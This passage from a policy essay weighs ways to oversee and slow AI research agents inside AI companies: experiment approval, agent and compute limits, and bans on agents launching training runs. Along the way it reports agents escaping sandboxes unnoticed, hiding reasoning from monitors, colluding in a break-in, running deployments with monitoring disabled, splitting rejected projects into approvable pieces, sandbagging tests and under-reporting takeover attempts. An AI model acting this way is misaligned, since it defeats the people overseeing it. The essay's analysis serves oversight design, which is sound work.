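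Most of the waiting probably has little to do with permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped on its own, only 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect diagnostic information such as test results (21%). The study covered customers, whose work may differ from that of Anthropic's researchers.

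The 80% figure does imply that an approval rule would compete for time that people are already short of. If a ten-hour session consists of two hours of agent work and eight of waiting, removing all the waiting would make it five times as fast, while adding an hour's wait for approval would make it 10% longer. But if the reviewer is an engineer who also answers questions from other agents, every minute spent on approvals makes those agents wait longer too. The share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents has already risen from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

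Agents also make poor use of the attention they get. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who complained that agents ask for help with trivial and urgent problems in the same tone. If agents wrote experiment proposals the same way, reviewers would struggle to tell which ones need more than a minute.

Amdahl's law implies that a company with fast agents gains most by shortening the human steps. If a rule required human approval for each experiment, the company could approve experiments faster without breaking it.

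### Whether approval remains a real decision

People who work with agents for a long time tend to stop approving each step. Claude Code asks for permission before every action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of the increase may come from people adjusting the settings to suit them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving every action to stepping in when something went wrong.

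That is probably a better way to run a coding project, but it is less reassuring as a safety check, because users mostly interrupted to get better work out of the agent. The most common reasons were that the agent needed technical context or a correction (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People also supervised harder tasks less closely. Among businesses that build their own products on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Mandatory approval would prevent users from turning off permission requests, but it wouldn't ensure that they read them.

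If a company approved twice as many code changes as before with faster review, and the share it later reversed did not rise, that would suggest that its reviewers could handle many more proposals without an obvious loss of quality. It would be weaker evidence about subtle problems, because a company reverses a change only if someone notices a problem and thinks it worth undoing. Broken software tends to attract complaints, but an experiment that gives a misleading answer, or a training change that makes the next model slightly less honest, could go unnoticed for months.

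*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people were generally unable to provide the oversight required of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. Green argued that the policies made matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms, since an agency could point to the human who had the final say. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. The algorithms in his survey mostly made predictions or recommendations about people, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, so the comparison with AI research is loose. An experienced researcher may be better at judging an experiment than an official is at judging a risk score.

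*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study cited by Pistillo and colleagues, provides some discouraging direct evidence on how agents influence experts' judgement about research. The experimenters secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and the human participants chose that option 86% of the time, although they were free to choose something else, as a reviewer would be under an approval rule. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which tends to go to whoever has the better information. An agent that has designed the experiment, written the code and drafted the proposal has most of the information.

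A reviewer who approves experiments one at a time can miss problems that arise only when they are combined. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that many violations appear only in a sequence of actions. Reading a confidential database and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other may leak the data. An agent could likewise split a project that a reviewer would reject into ten routine experiments that the reviewer would approve. The paper offers no experimental evidence, but its argument suggests that each proposal should list the agent's earlier related work so that the reviewer can assess the experiments as a series.

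A reviewer might also read the reasoning that an agent wrote down while planning the experiment, but this record is becoming less reliable. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated, according to the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

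*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests covered this only under explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

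The company would also have to secure the scheduler, which accepts only approved jobs, against agents that can write code well enough to look for a way around it. The institute has tested models against barriers of the same general kind, simulated sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach. Researchers told the models to break out while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the tests, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all tests. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

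### Five ways to make approval workable

A company could require approval only for experiments above a compute threshold. If 1% of the 30,000 daily proposals exceeded it, 38 people could review all 300 in a day, at an hour each. An hour's wait adds 1.4% to an experiment that runs for three days, so the threshold would barely slow research, and people would know much more about the largest experiments. They would learn nothing about the small ones, where most new ideas begin. Compute is also a poor measure of danger, since an agent could test ways to switch off a monitor with very little of it. And an agent could divide a large experiment into pieces that each fall below the threshold, unless the rule counts related jobs together. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies disclose how much compute agents can use on experiments at their own discretion, which would let outsiders judge whether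 a threshold was set too high to matter.

Pre-approved research programmes would further reduce the number of decisions. A person approves a question, a budget and a set of methods, and the agents then run any experiments within those bounds. People already use coding agents in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in a typical session people decide most of what to do and Claude decides most of how to do it. Programmes would cause little delay and would keep people informed about the direction of research. But the Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and a human only set the direction would have fully complied. If approvals lasted a year and covered anything that might improve the next model, the rule would neither slow research nor inform anyone. Approvals that expire sooner and cover narrower questions would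 help, as would a duty to report any departure from the plan.

Random deep review means examining a random sample of proposals closely instead of checking them all. The 500 hours needed to spend one minute on each of 30,000 proposals would also allow a full hour on each of 500. Any one proposal would have a 1.7% chance of being reviewed, so a single bad experiment would almost certainly get through. But many agents are copies of the same model and may misbehave in the same way. If 100 of the day's proposals contained the same trick, there would be an 81% chance of reviewing at least one of them. The reviewer would still have to recognise the trick, but would have an hour to do it. If the other 29,500 experiments go ahead without waiting, random review hardly slows research, and people would probably learn more about what agents do than they would from skimming.

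A daily quota of approvals is the only one of these designs sure to slow research, provided the number is low enough. With 5,000 approvals a day, the company can start at most 5,000 experiments, however quickly its staff read. Reviewers also have less reason to skim, because finishing early doesn't let them approve more. A staff of about 104 could spend ten minutes on each approved proposal, though they would need some extra time to choose among the 30,000 proposals. The company could get around the quota by packing more work into each proposal. To prevent that, the rule would need a maximum size, such as 100 chip-hours per approval, which would limit agents to 500,000 chip-hours a day. A limit on compute alone could then produce the same slowdown, so the human review is worth doing only if people learn something from it.

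AI-assisted review, by contrast, helps people get through more proposals. An AI system reads the code, summarises the proposal and points out anything odd. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI systems to approve or block some of their coding agents' actions without waiting for a person. An AI reviewer could read every line of all 30,000 proposals, which people can't. But it may share blind spots with the agents it checks, particularly if they run on the same model. Pistillo and colleagues also note that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. If the human simply accepts the AI reviewer's recommendation, the approval rule neither slows research nor informs people. It would be better for the AI system to look for differences between a proposal's description of the experiment and what its code does. People could then read the proposals where it finds differences, along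 with a random sample of the rest.

A company can test whether any of these arrangements works. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. American airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the regulator already knows. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI reviewers by planting failures in records of real agent work, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. The scores would probably overstate how well reviewers usually perform, since people take more care when they suspect a test, but they would still be more informative than a count of approvals. If reviewers approved 90 of 100 planted proposals, the company could give them more time or better information and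 run the test again.

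## Limiting how many agents run at once

An agent limit takes less staff time than an approval rule, because nobody has to judge individual experiments. Once the company reaches the limit, its software blocks new agents from starting until a running one stops. How much this slows research depends on what counts toward the limit and how much the agents above it were contributing.

### What to count

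Sessions are the simplest thing to count, where a session is one agent working through one assignment. A stricter rule would also count sub-agents, which an agent starts to do parts of its job. A regulator could instead limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) the agents process each day, or how much compute goes to internal inference (running models inside the company).

Counting sessions is the weakest option because a company can get more work out of each session. It can run the model faster, keep the session going for more hours a day, let the agent start helper agents, or switch to a more capable model.

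Helper agents can improve results and save time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation in which a lead agent can hire up to eight specialists. With all eight available, its score on a set of hard mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Across 12 benchmarks, organisations did about as well as a single agent that used the same number of tokens, but took about a third of the time. They didn't help on coding benchmarks, so the gain for research agents may be smaller. If a limit applied to sessions, all nine agents would count as one.

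A better model can also replace many agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, had agents turn an advanced mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. One agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol beat a team of ten running on a much smaller model. Any limit on the number of agents therefore encourages a company to run every agent on its most capable model, which may be the hardest to oversee.

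These effects multiply. Suppose a company may run 3,000 sessions. With its old model, each session works ten hours a day, needs five hours for each attempt at a task, and succeeds half the time. Each session therefore makes two attempts and completes one task a day, so the company completes 3,000. A new model is twice as fast, works 20 hours a day because it needs less help, and succeeds three-quarters of the time. Each session now makes eight attempts and completes six tasks a day, so the company completes 18,000 with the same number of sessions. If each agent also starts two equally productive helpers, the total is 54,000.

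| What the rule limits | Tasks a day, old model | Tasks a day, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions, with two helpers each after the upgrade | 3,000 | 54,000 |
| Agents, including helpers | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Tokens | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Compute, if the new model needs half as much per token | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Compute, if the new model needs twice as much per token | 3,000 | 2,250 |

The last three rows assume that each attempt takes as many tokens as before. A token limit then holds the number of attempts at 6,000 a day, and output rises only because more of them succeed. But a company can get around a token limit by using a bigger model that achieves more with each token. A compute limit counts the extra compute the bigger model uses per token, so compute is probably the best of the four measures.

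Even a compute limit allows more research as models improve. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the economics of an AI company and assumes that, over the period in which AI takes over research, the best available model becomes ten times as fast at research on the same compute. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the amount of research constant.

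Another difficulty is deciding what to count toward the total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes an accounting scheme in which internal inference includes safety evaluations and a model's practice attempts during post-training, as well as the work of coding agents. A limit on the whole category would give a company a reason to test its models less. The scheme would also record which agent started each research job and which further agents that job started. A company with these records could count helper agents, or separate agents' work from testing, with little extra effort.

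### Why the first large cut may cost little

Many agents working on the same problem often find the same things. Wang and colleagues measured this on 12 tasks where a computer can score every attempt, such as speeding up code for AI chips. Each agent worked alone for 12 hours, and only the best result counted. Going from one agent to about 100 improved the best result, and 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of that improvement. So switching off four-fifths of the agents lost between 6% and 40% of it.

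If agents' scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts is on average

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It rises slowly, from 1.54 for ten draws to 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, the mean was 52.1 points and the standard deviation 11.8, so the formula gives 81.7 points for the best of 100 agents and 70.3 for the best of ten. A cut of nine-tenths would lower the best score by 14%.

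A company could recover some of this loss by organising the remaining agents better. When Wang and colleagues let ten agents share notes on the same task, the team scored 79.0 on average, close to what the formula predicts for 100 agents working alone. But a single team of 100 did worse than a single team of 64 on all four tasks where they tried it. Doubling an agent's working time from six hours to 12 raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

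Sharing notes doesn't prevent all duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that worked on a piece of software and could see each other's notes and completed attempts. Within 13 minutes, two of them each built the same two features, and neither second version improved the best score. They duplicated the first feature because each chose it before the other's work was visible. For the second, one agent had announced its plan in a note, but the other would have had to reread that note to know.

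Some research problems may gain nothing from a few more agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel instead of one helped on three of four tasks and raised the average best score on a programming-contest problem by 21%. It made no difference on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to what agents do inside AI companies, though a single task is weak evidence.

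*AIRA_2* (2026) offers a general formula for how well N agents do in time t, on a scale from 0 to 100:

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ depend on the task. Once there are many agents, each doubling of N adds about the same amount to g, and P rises more slowly as it nears 100. But the researchers chose this formula partly because it has diminishing returns, so the measured results are better evidence of diminishing returns than the formula is.

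All these experiments put many agents on one problem, whereas a company has thousands of problems. Suppose it runs 30,000 agents, with 100 on each of 300 problems. If a limit of 6,000 leaves 20 on each problem, the company keeps most of the benefit on every problem. If each agent were doing a different job, the same limit would force the company to drop 24,000 jobs. The loss might still be small if many of the jobs were worth little. Companies haven't published enough about how they divide up their agents to show which case is closer to the truth.

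Agents may also be redundant because they are waiting for chips, as in the earlier example where a tenfold cut lowered output by only 8%.

A second fivefold cut in the number of agents loses more than the first. By the formula for the best of N attempts, going from 100 agents to 20 loses about a quarter of the improvement that 100 agents give over one, and going from 20 to four loses another third of it. For some problems, a company may want as many agents as it can get. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Perhaps 1,000 would have been enough, but a limit of 3,000 would have ruled out the attempt as OpenAI made it.

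### A ceiling on the share of compute for capabilities research

If agents are hard to count and many of them may be redundant, a regulator could instead limit the total compute a company uses for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen proposed this in November 2026. Their limit would cover experiments, training runs, the preparation of training data, and any agents that help with these. The company could divide its allowance between agents and other uses as it chose. If it ran short of chips for experiments, it could switch off some agents, so this rule probably gives up less useful research per unit of compute removed than a limit on agents alone. It is also much harder to evade through a clever choice of agent.

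They illustrate the idea with two allocations of a company's compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safety and other research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining one or two per cent is customer work that the company also uses to train its models. The starting point looks realistic because, according to Gan, one frontier company's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, though not all of that is capabilities research.

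Dean and Larsen's forecast uses a slightly stricter ceiling of 15%, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress extremely fast, by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement. They say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the plan.

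Gan's model gives a way to check whether a year is plausible. In it, the pace of progress is

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is the company's total compute, x is the share that goes to capabilities research, and φ(F) is how productive a research model of capability F is. With ε set to ½, halving the share reduces the pace by 29%, not by half. Cutting it from 64% to 15% reduces the pace by 52%.

But that is only the immediate effect. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, roughly as fast as Anthropic's compute spending has been growing. A company limited to 15% would need 4.3 times as much total compute to regain the research compute it had before the limit, which would take about 12.6 months. From then on, its research compute would grow as it would have without the limit, but 12.6 months later. The company would still make some progress in the meantime, so the limit would delay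 any given capability by less than 12.6 months.

This upper bound doesn't depend on ε or on how quickly better models speed up research. With Gan's value for ε, a milestone that the company would otherwise reach in 18 months arrives about nine months late, which is reasonably close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year. The delay would be longer if compute grew more slowly, and shorter if the company earned more by serving customers and spent the money on chips.

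So limiting agents to a constant share of compute slows research sharply at first and then causes little further delay. In the example, almost five of the nine months' delay come while the company makes the progress it would otherwise have made in the first six months. A ceiling on chip-hours would keep slowing research, because it wouldn't rise as the company added compute.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the same criticism of constant shares in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Constant shares add most of the extra time at relatively low capability levels, but the group would most like to slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems could do more of the safety research. It suggests that governments measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares as capabilities rise. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also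 favors adjustable ceilings over a fixed pause, because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable.

The August proposal would set minimum shares of compute for uses other than capabilities research, rather than capping that research directly. The minimums might be 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That would leave 5% for capabilities research, including both training and agents.

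Publication is meant to spare regulators from having to tell safety research from capabilities research, which the group expects them to find very difficult. If a company used the 25% to find a better training method, it would pay for all the work and then have to give the result to its competitors, so it would have little reason to do this. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of published research to avoid leaking them, and research on outdated systems may be less useful for safety. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, start with a minimum of about 5%, and raise it only if the arrangement seemed to produce more safety progress than capabilities progress.

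To forecast the effects, the AI Futures Project assumed that the rule would start once AI could do all of a company's software engineering. It also assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective share for capabilities research 10%. If safety research helped twice as much, the effective share would be 15%, the same as Dean and Larsen's ceiling.

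### Whether companies would game it

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht calls such rules input limits because they restrict the resources that go into AI progress. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht grants that they are easy to measure and agree on, but objects that they seem "fairly easy to game".

Proponents of these limits have listed several ways a company could evade them. It could pay another firm to generate training data on that firm's chips, so the work wouldn't appear in its own total. It could train on the answers its models gave to customers, so that some of the compute for serving customers would in effect go toward the next model. Or it could label capabilities research as something else. The August proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, which would rule out the first two methods in principle.

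Misclassification may be harder to prevent because nobody has to lie. If a project will get more chips by counting as safety research, its staff can usually find a sincere reason why it should count. Dean and Larsen agree that their basic method of logging and classifying jobs wouldn't withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They argue that more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company with a 15% ceiling might be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows. By Gan's formula, its research would go about 18% faster than intended, but the limit would still have most of its effect.

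They would also have each company publish descriptions of a random sample of the projects it doesn't count as capabilities research, perhaps 30 at a time, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 5% of the compute in this category really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 79% chance of including at least one such project, though readers would still have to recognise it from the description.

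The definition of capabilities research can also make gaming the limit less rewarding. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want the limit to work even if companies rename or rearrange their projects. They would rather count some harmless work than miss useful capabilities research, and they would mostly ignore activities that need little compute. They accept a more complicated boundary that excludes some kinds of work, so that companies have a reason to shift compute to customers or safety research. Counting everything an AI company does would be simpler and leave nothing to argue about, but it would remove that reason.

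Lifland (2026) replies more generally in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can break almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that auditors don't know about. Enforcing a waiting period for new models requires proof that no hidden chips are running them, and a ban on training runs requires proof that no hidden chips are being used for training. Governments will therefore need to audit compute whichever rule they choose, so gaming is not a special objection to limiting how many agents run at once.

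That is a good answer to someone who prefers a different restriction, but it doesn't show that any of these restrictions would work. A ceiling on capabilities research has the extra weakness that somebody has to decide what each job is for, which a launch ban doesn't require, at least for large runs.

Leicht proposes combining input limits with safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and with limits on how much progress they may make in a given time. A limit on progress would remove much of the reward for hiding compute, because companies couldn't use the extra research to progress faster without breaking the rule. However, it would give them a reason to make their models look worse on the tests that measure progress. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and searching the company's research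 for signs of deliberate underperformance.

### Fewer agents in smaller groups

Limiting how many agents run at once can make them safer to run even if it doesn't slow research, because fewer agents can do less before anybody stops them. If 30,000 agents misbehaved together for two and a half hours, the time OpenAI needed to stop its flagged run, they would do 75,000 hours of work, compared with 7,500 hours for 3,000 agents.

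Agents that can communicate pose an extra risk because one agent's bad idea can spread to the others, and they can divide up the work of acting on it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by acting together. Zarov and colleagues worry especially about groups because a group that performs better as it grows has a reason to acquire more resources, and one with long-term goals may be hard to shut down.

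Their experiments give some early evidence on how training affects groups of agents. The groups faced three test scenarios: an attempt to take control from humans, a cyberattack, and a demand to sign a falsified safety report. At every stage of training, almost all the agents refused to take part. But as training went on, they became less likely to report the takeover attempt and the cyberattack to a human. They reported the demand to sign less often midway through training, but the rate then recovered.

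A likely explanation is that the training rewarded the group's results and never rewarded reporting to anyone outside it, though Zarov and colleagues didn't test this. The refusals are encouraging, but the fall in reporting matters because people who oversee thousands of agents may depend on the honest ones to warn them about the others.

A company could respond by dividing its agents into small groups that can't contact one another. This doesn't have to slow research. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ten separate teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they compared the two. Separate groups are also more likely to try different approaches, and a person can compare their findings to spot a mistake or a trick that one group has adopted.

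Banning communication would reduce performance more. On average across the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher than 100 agents working alone. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested research agents on speeding up code for AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and took on specialised roles produced code with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than independent agents did. Companies will want to keep at least some of these gains.

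Separate message boards are not enough to keep groups apart, because agents can also leave notes for one another in shared code, files or experiment logs. Giving every group its own copy of everything would be impractical, but a company could let each group read the shared code and require another process to check any changes before other groups see them. It could also record all messages and limit how many agents can read each one. A ceiling on compute would not keep groups apart, since a company could use its whole allowance to run one enormous group.

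## Barring agents from starting training runs

Under a launch ban, agents can still suggest a training run, write its code, prepare its data and check its settings, but a person has to start it.

The job scheduler is the obvious place to enforce this ban, because it accepts training jobs only from accounts with the right credentials (digital keys that prove who is making the request). Under a strict ban, agents have no scheduler credentials. A looser ban gives them credentials with a size limit, so an agent could start a job of up to, say, 1,000 chip-hours, but larger jobs would have to wait for a person.

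Agents often work through an engineer's account, and if they inherit the engineer's permissions, they can start training runs despite the ban. They need their own accounts, and the step reserved for humans should require something an agent can't supply, such as a physical security key. The company also has to monitor chips it allocates for other purposes, because an agent given 500 chips to test a model could use them to train one.

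Hardware failures sometimes stop large runs, and if only a person could restart a run, thousands of chips might sit idle all night. It seems reasonable to let agents resume an approved run from its last saved copy, and to treat any change to the data or the reward signal as a new run. It is harder to decide whether agents should be able to stop a run. A needless pause wastes money but does little other harm, so there is a good case for letting agents pause a run that looks faulty. But an agent that could end any run could end a safety experiment, and Pistillo and colleagues list shutdowns of training runs among the decisions that companies could reserve for people.

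### Pretraining, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and test runs

For pretraining, a human start costs almost nothing: a two-hour meeting before a three-month run adds 0.1% to its length.

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses a reward signal, often involves running code, so a model in training acts as a large group of agents before anyone has finished testing it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problems that led to the July break-in began during such training runs. On 12 May, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Anyone who starts a reinforcement learning run also starts new agents, and needs to know what those agents can access.

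A ban that covered only pretraining would also miss much of what makes models more capable. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree to limits based on this loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them: loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, companies can change the number by changing how they train or test, and a ceiling on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

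The OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison show how far loss and capability can diverge. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same text-prediction loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. If people started every pretraining run and agents started all later training, agents would control the stage that probably accounts for most of these differences.

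Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. It can be very cheap, but it can make a model less honest or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Tests may not reveal the change. Pistillo and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers trained to be misaligned and that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish from ordinary models.

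In test runs, agents train small models to compare methods and then throw the models away. There are far too many of these runs for a person to look at each one.

### Large runs only, or every run

The central difficulty with a launch ban is that most new methods begin in those throwaway models. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would then occupy 100,000 chips for about a month, and a test of 10^22 operations would occupy 100 chips for about three days. Agents could run 1,000 of these tests on a tenth of the compute in the large run. If the ban applied only to runs of at least 10^26 operations, each test would be one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so agents could start it themselves.

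If one of the tests leads to a method that makes training twice as efficient, the next large run produces a better model for the same money. The ban requires a person to start that run, but it delays neither the discovery of the method nor its use.

Extending the ban to every run would close the gap, but it would be almost the same as requiring human approval for each experiment, and it would need the same hundreds or thousands of reviewers. Agents would have slightly more freedom than under an approval rule, because they could still do work that doesn't require training, such as improving prompts and tools or making finished models run faster.

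Under both versions, a company could also comply without meaningful human review. An agent could write a script and send a short summary to a person, who presses "run", and the result would be the same model the agent would have produced alone. The price of a large run offers some protection, since few managers would commit 100,000 chips for a month without a discussion.

Requiring a human to start each training run is a stronger check if that person must first write down how the run differs from the last one and what results would make the company stop it.

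It may be better to restrict runs by what they change than by their size. The company could let agents train as many throwaway models as their compute budget allows, but require a person to start any run that changes a model the company uses or plans to use. This rule would cover a small fine-tuning run on one of those models but exempt a much larger run whose model will be discarded. To enforce it, the company would have to keep the weights of the protected models (the numbers that make up a trained model) where agents can't copy or overwrite them. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was tightening control of access to weights. If a throwaway model turned out to be good enough to use, a person would have to approve the change in its status.

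Setting the limit there wouldn't slow the discovery of new methods either. But people would know about every change to the models that matter most, and they could probably review those changes without hiring hundreds of staff.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

A ban on agents launching training runs of 10^26 operations or more would have let them start most of Anthropic's important runs in 2026 without asking anyone. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said many of them used far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure covers post-training as well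 as pretraining.

The ban might still have covered the largest ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more. The phrase "far fewer" gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can tell how many models a lower threshold would have covered.

Any fixed threshold also covers less as methods improve. If methods become m times as efficient each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability after t years is

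C(t) = C(0)/m^t

The table starts from a model that needs 10^26 operations today. The lowest and highest rates span the range of published estimates, and the middle one is only an illustration.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^24 |

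Agents contribute to this decline. A ban on large runs still allows them to do the small experiments that make training more efficient, which gradually weakens the ban by letting a company build the same model with a run below the threshold.

A company could respond by setting a much lower threshold, which it could enforce more easily than an international inspector could. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on finding large clusters of chips. One proposal, Plan A, rested on the assumption that companies could safely publish their methods because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs a smaller cluster than expected, inspectors have many more places to look. But a company's own scheduler receives small jobs as well as large ones, so a lower threshold makes runs no harder to find, though it takes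 more of people's time.

The limit should apply to the total computation used to train a model over its whole history. Otherwise, an agent allowed 10^24 operations per job could train one model in 100 consecutive jobs, each continuing from the last saved copy, and reach 10^26 without exceeding its limit. Pistillo and colleagues list choosing a saved copy as the basis for further development among consequential decisions, which fits this way of counting.

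Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a company staffed by the world's most brilliant people, but with one-hundredth of the compute, would probably progress more slowly than frontier companies do today. This is a reason to limit the total compute that agents can use at their own discretion, not just the size of each run. But that cap would itself be an agent limit, and it would cause most of the slowdown.

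### Authorization and the next model

If a launch ban has little effect on speed, the argument for it has to rest on control. Starting a costly run is an example of what Pistillo and colleagues call authorization. In late 2026, senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees still make these decisions, so a launch ban would change nothing at first for the largest runs. It would matter later, when the human decision might be one of the last things slowing research and a company might be tempted to hand that decision to an agent.

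An agent that controlled training could tamper with the training data, the examples used to teach a model which answers people prefer, or the system that supplies the reward. Tampering with any of these could start the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe.

However, most of this tampering doesn't require permission to start a run, because agents already prepare the data and supply the reward signal. The person starting the run would see nothing unusual and would go ahead. To catch the tampering, someone would have to inspect samples of the data and rewards, preferably with tools the agents didn't write. A launch ban provides a convenient time for that inspection but doesn't ensure that it happens.

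The ban protects better against secret training runs. Pistillo and colleagues quote METR's judgement that agents inside AI companies plausibly have "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", in which agents would run outside the company's control. An agent that could also train models in secret could produce one that the company had never tested for safety.

Approving a training run at the start also doesn't guarantee anything about what happens weeks later. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the model behind the July break-in, it found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems had become more common as the run went on, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. Forbidden communication between agents had also increased. The people who started the run couldn't have seen any of this beforehand.

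A launch credential could therefore expire after a week. A 12-week run would need 11 renewals, but if people reviewed the model's recent behaviour while training continued, the renewals would delay the run only when reviewers found a problem. OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for emergencies. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

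OpenAI's response to the incident also shows that people can slow research by using their control over launches. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned frontier run was still on hold, while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI said the work had come at significant cost and had delayed frontier research. A ban on agents launching runs would leave such decisions to people, but it would slow research only if they were willing to refuse runs.

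### Whether limits on permissions hold

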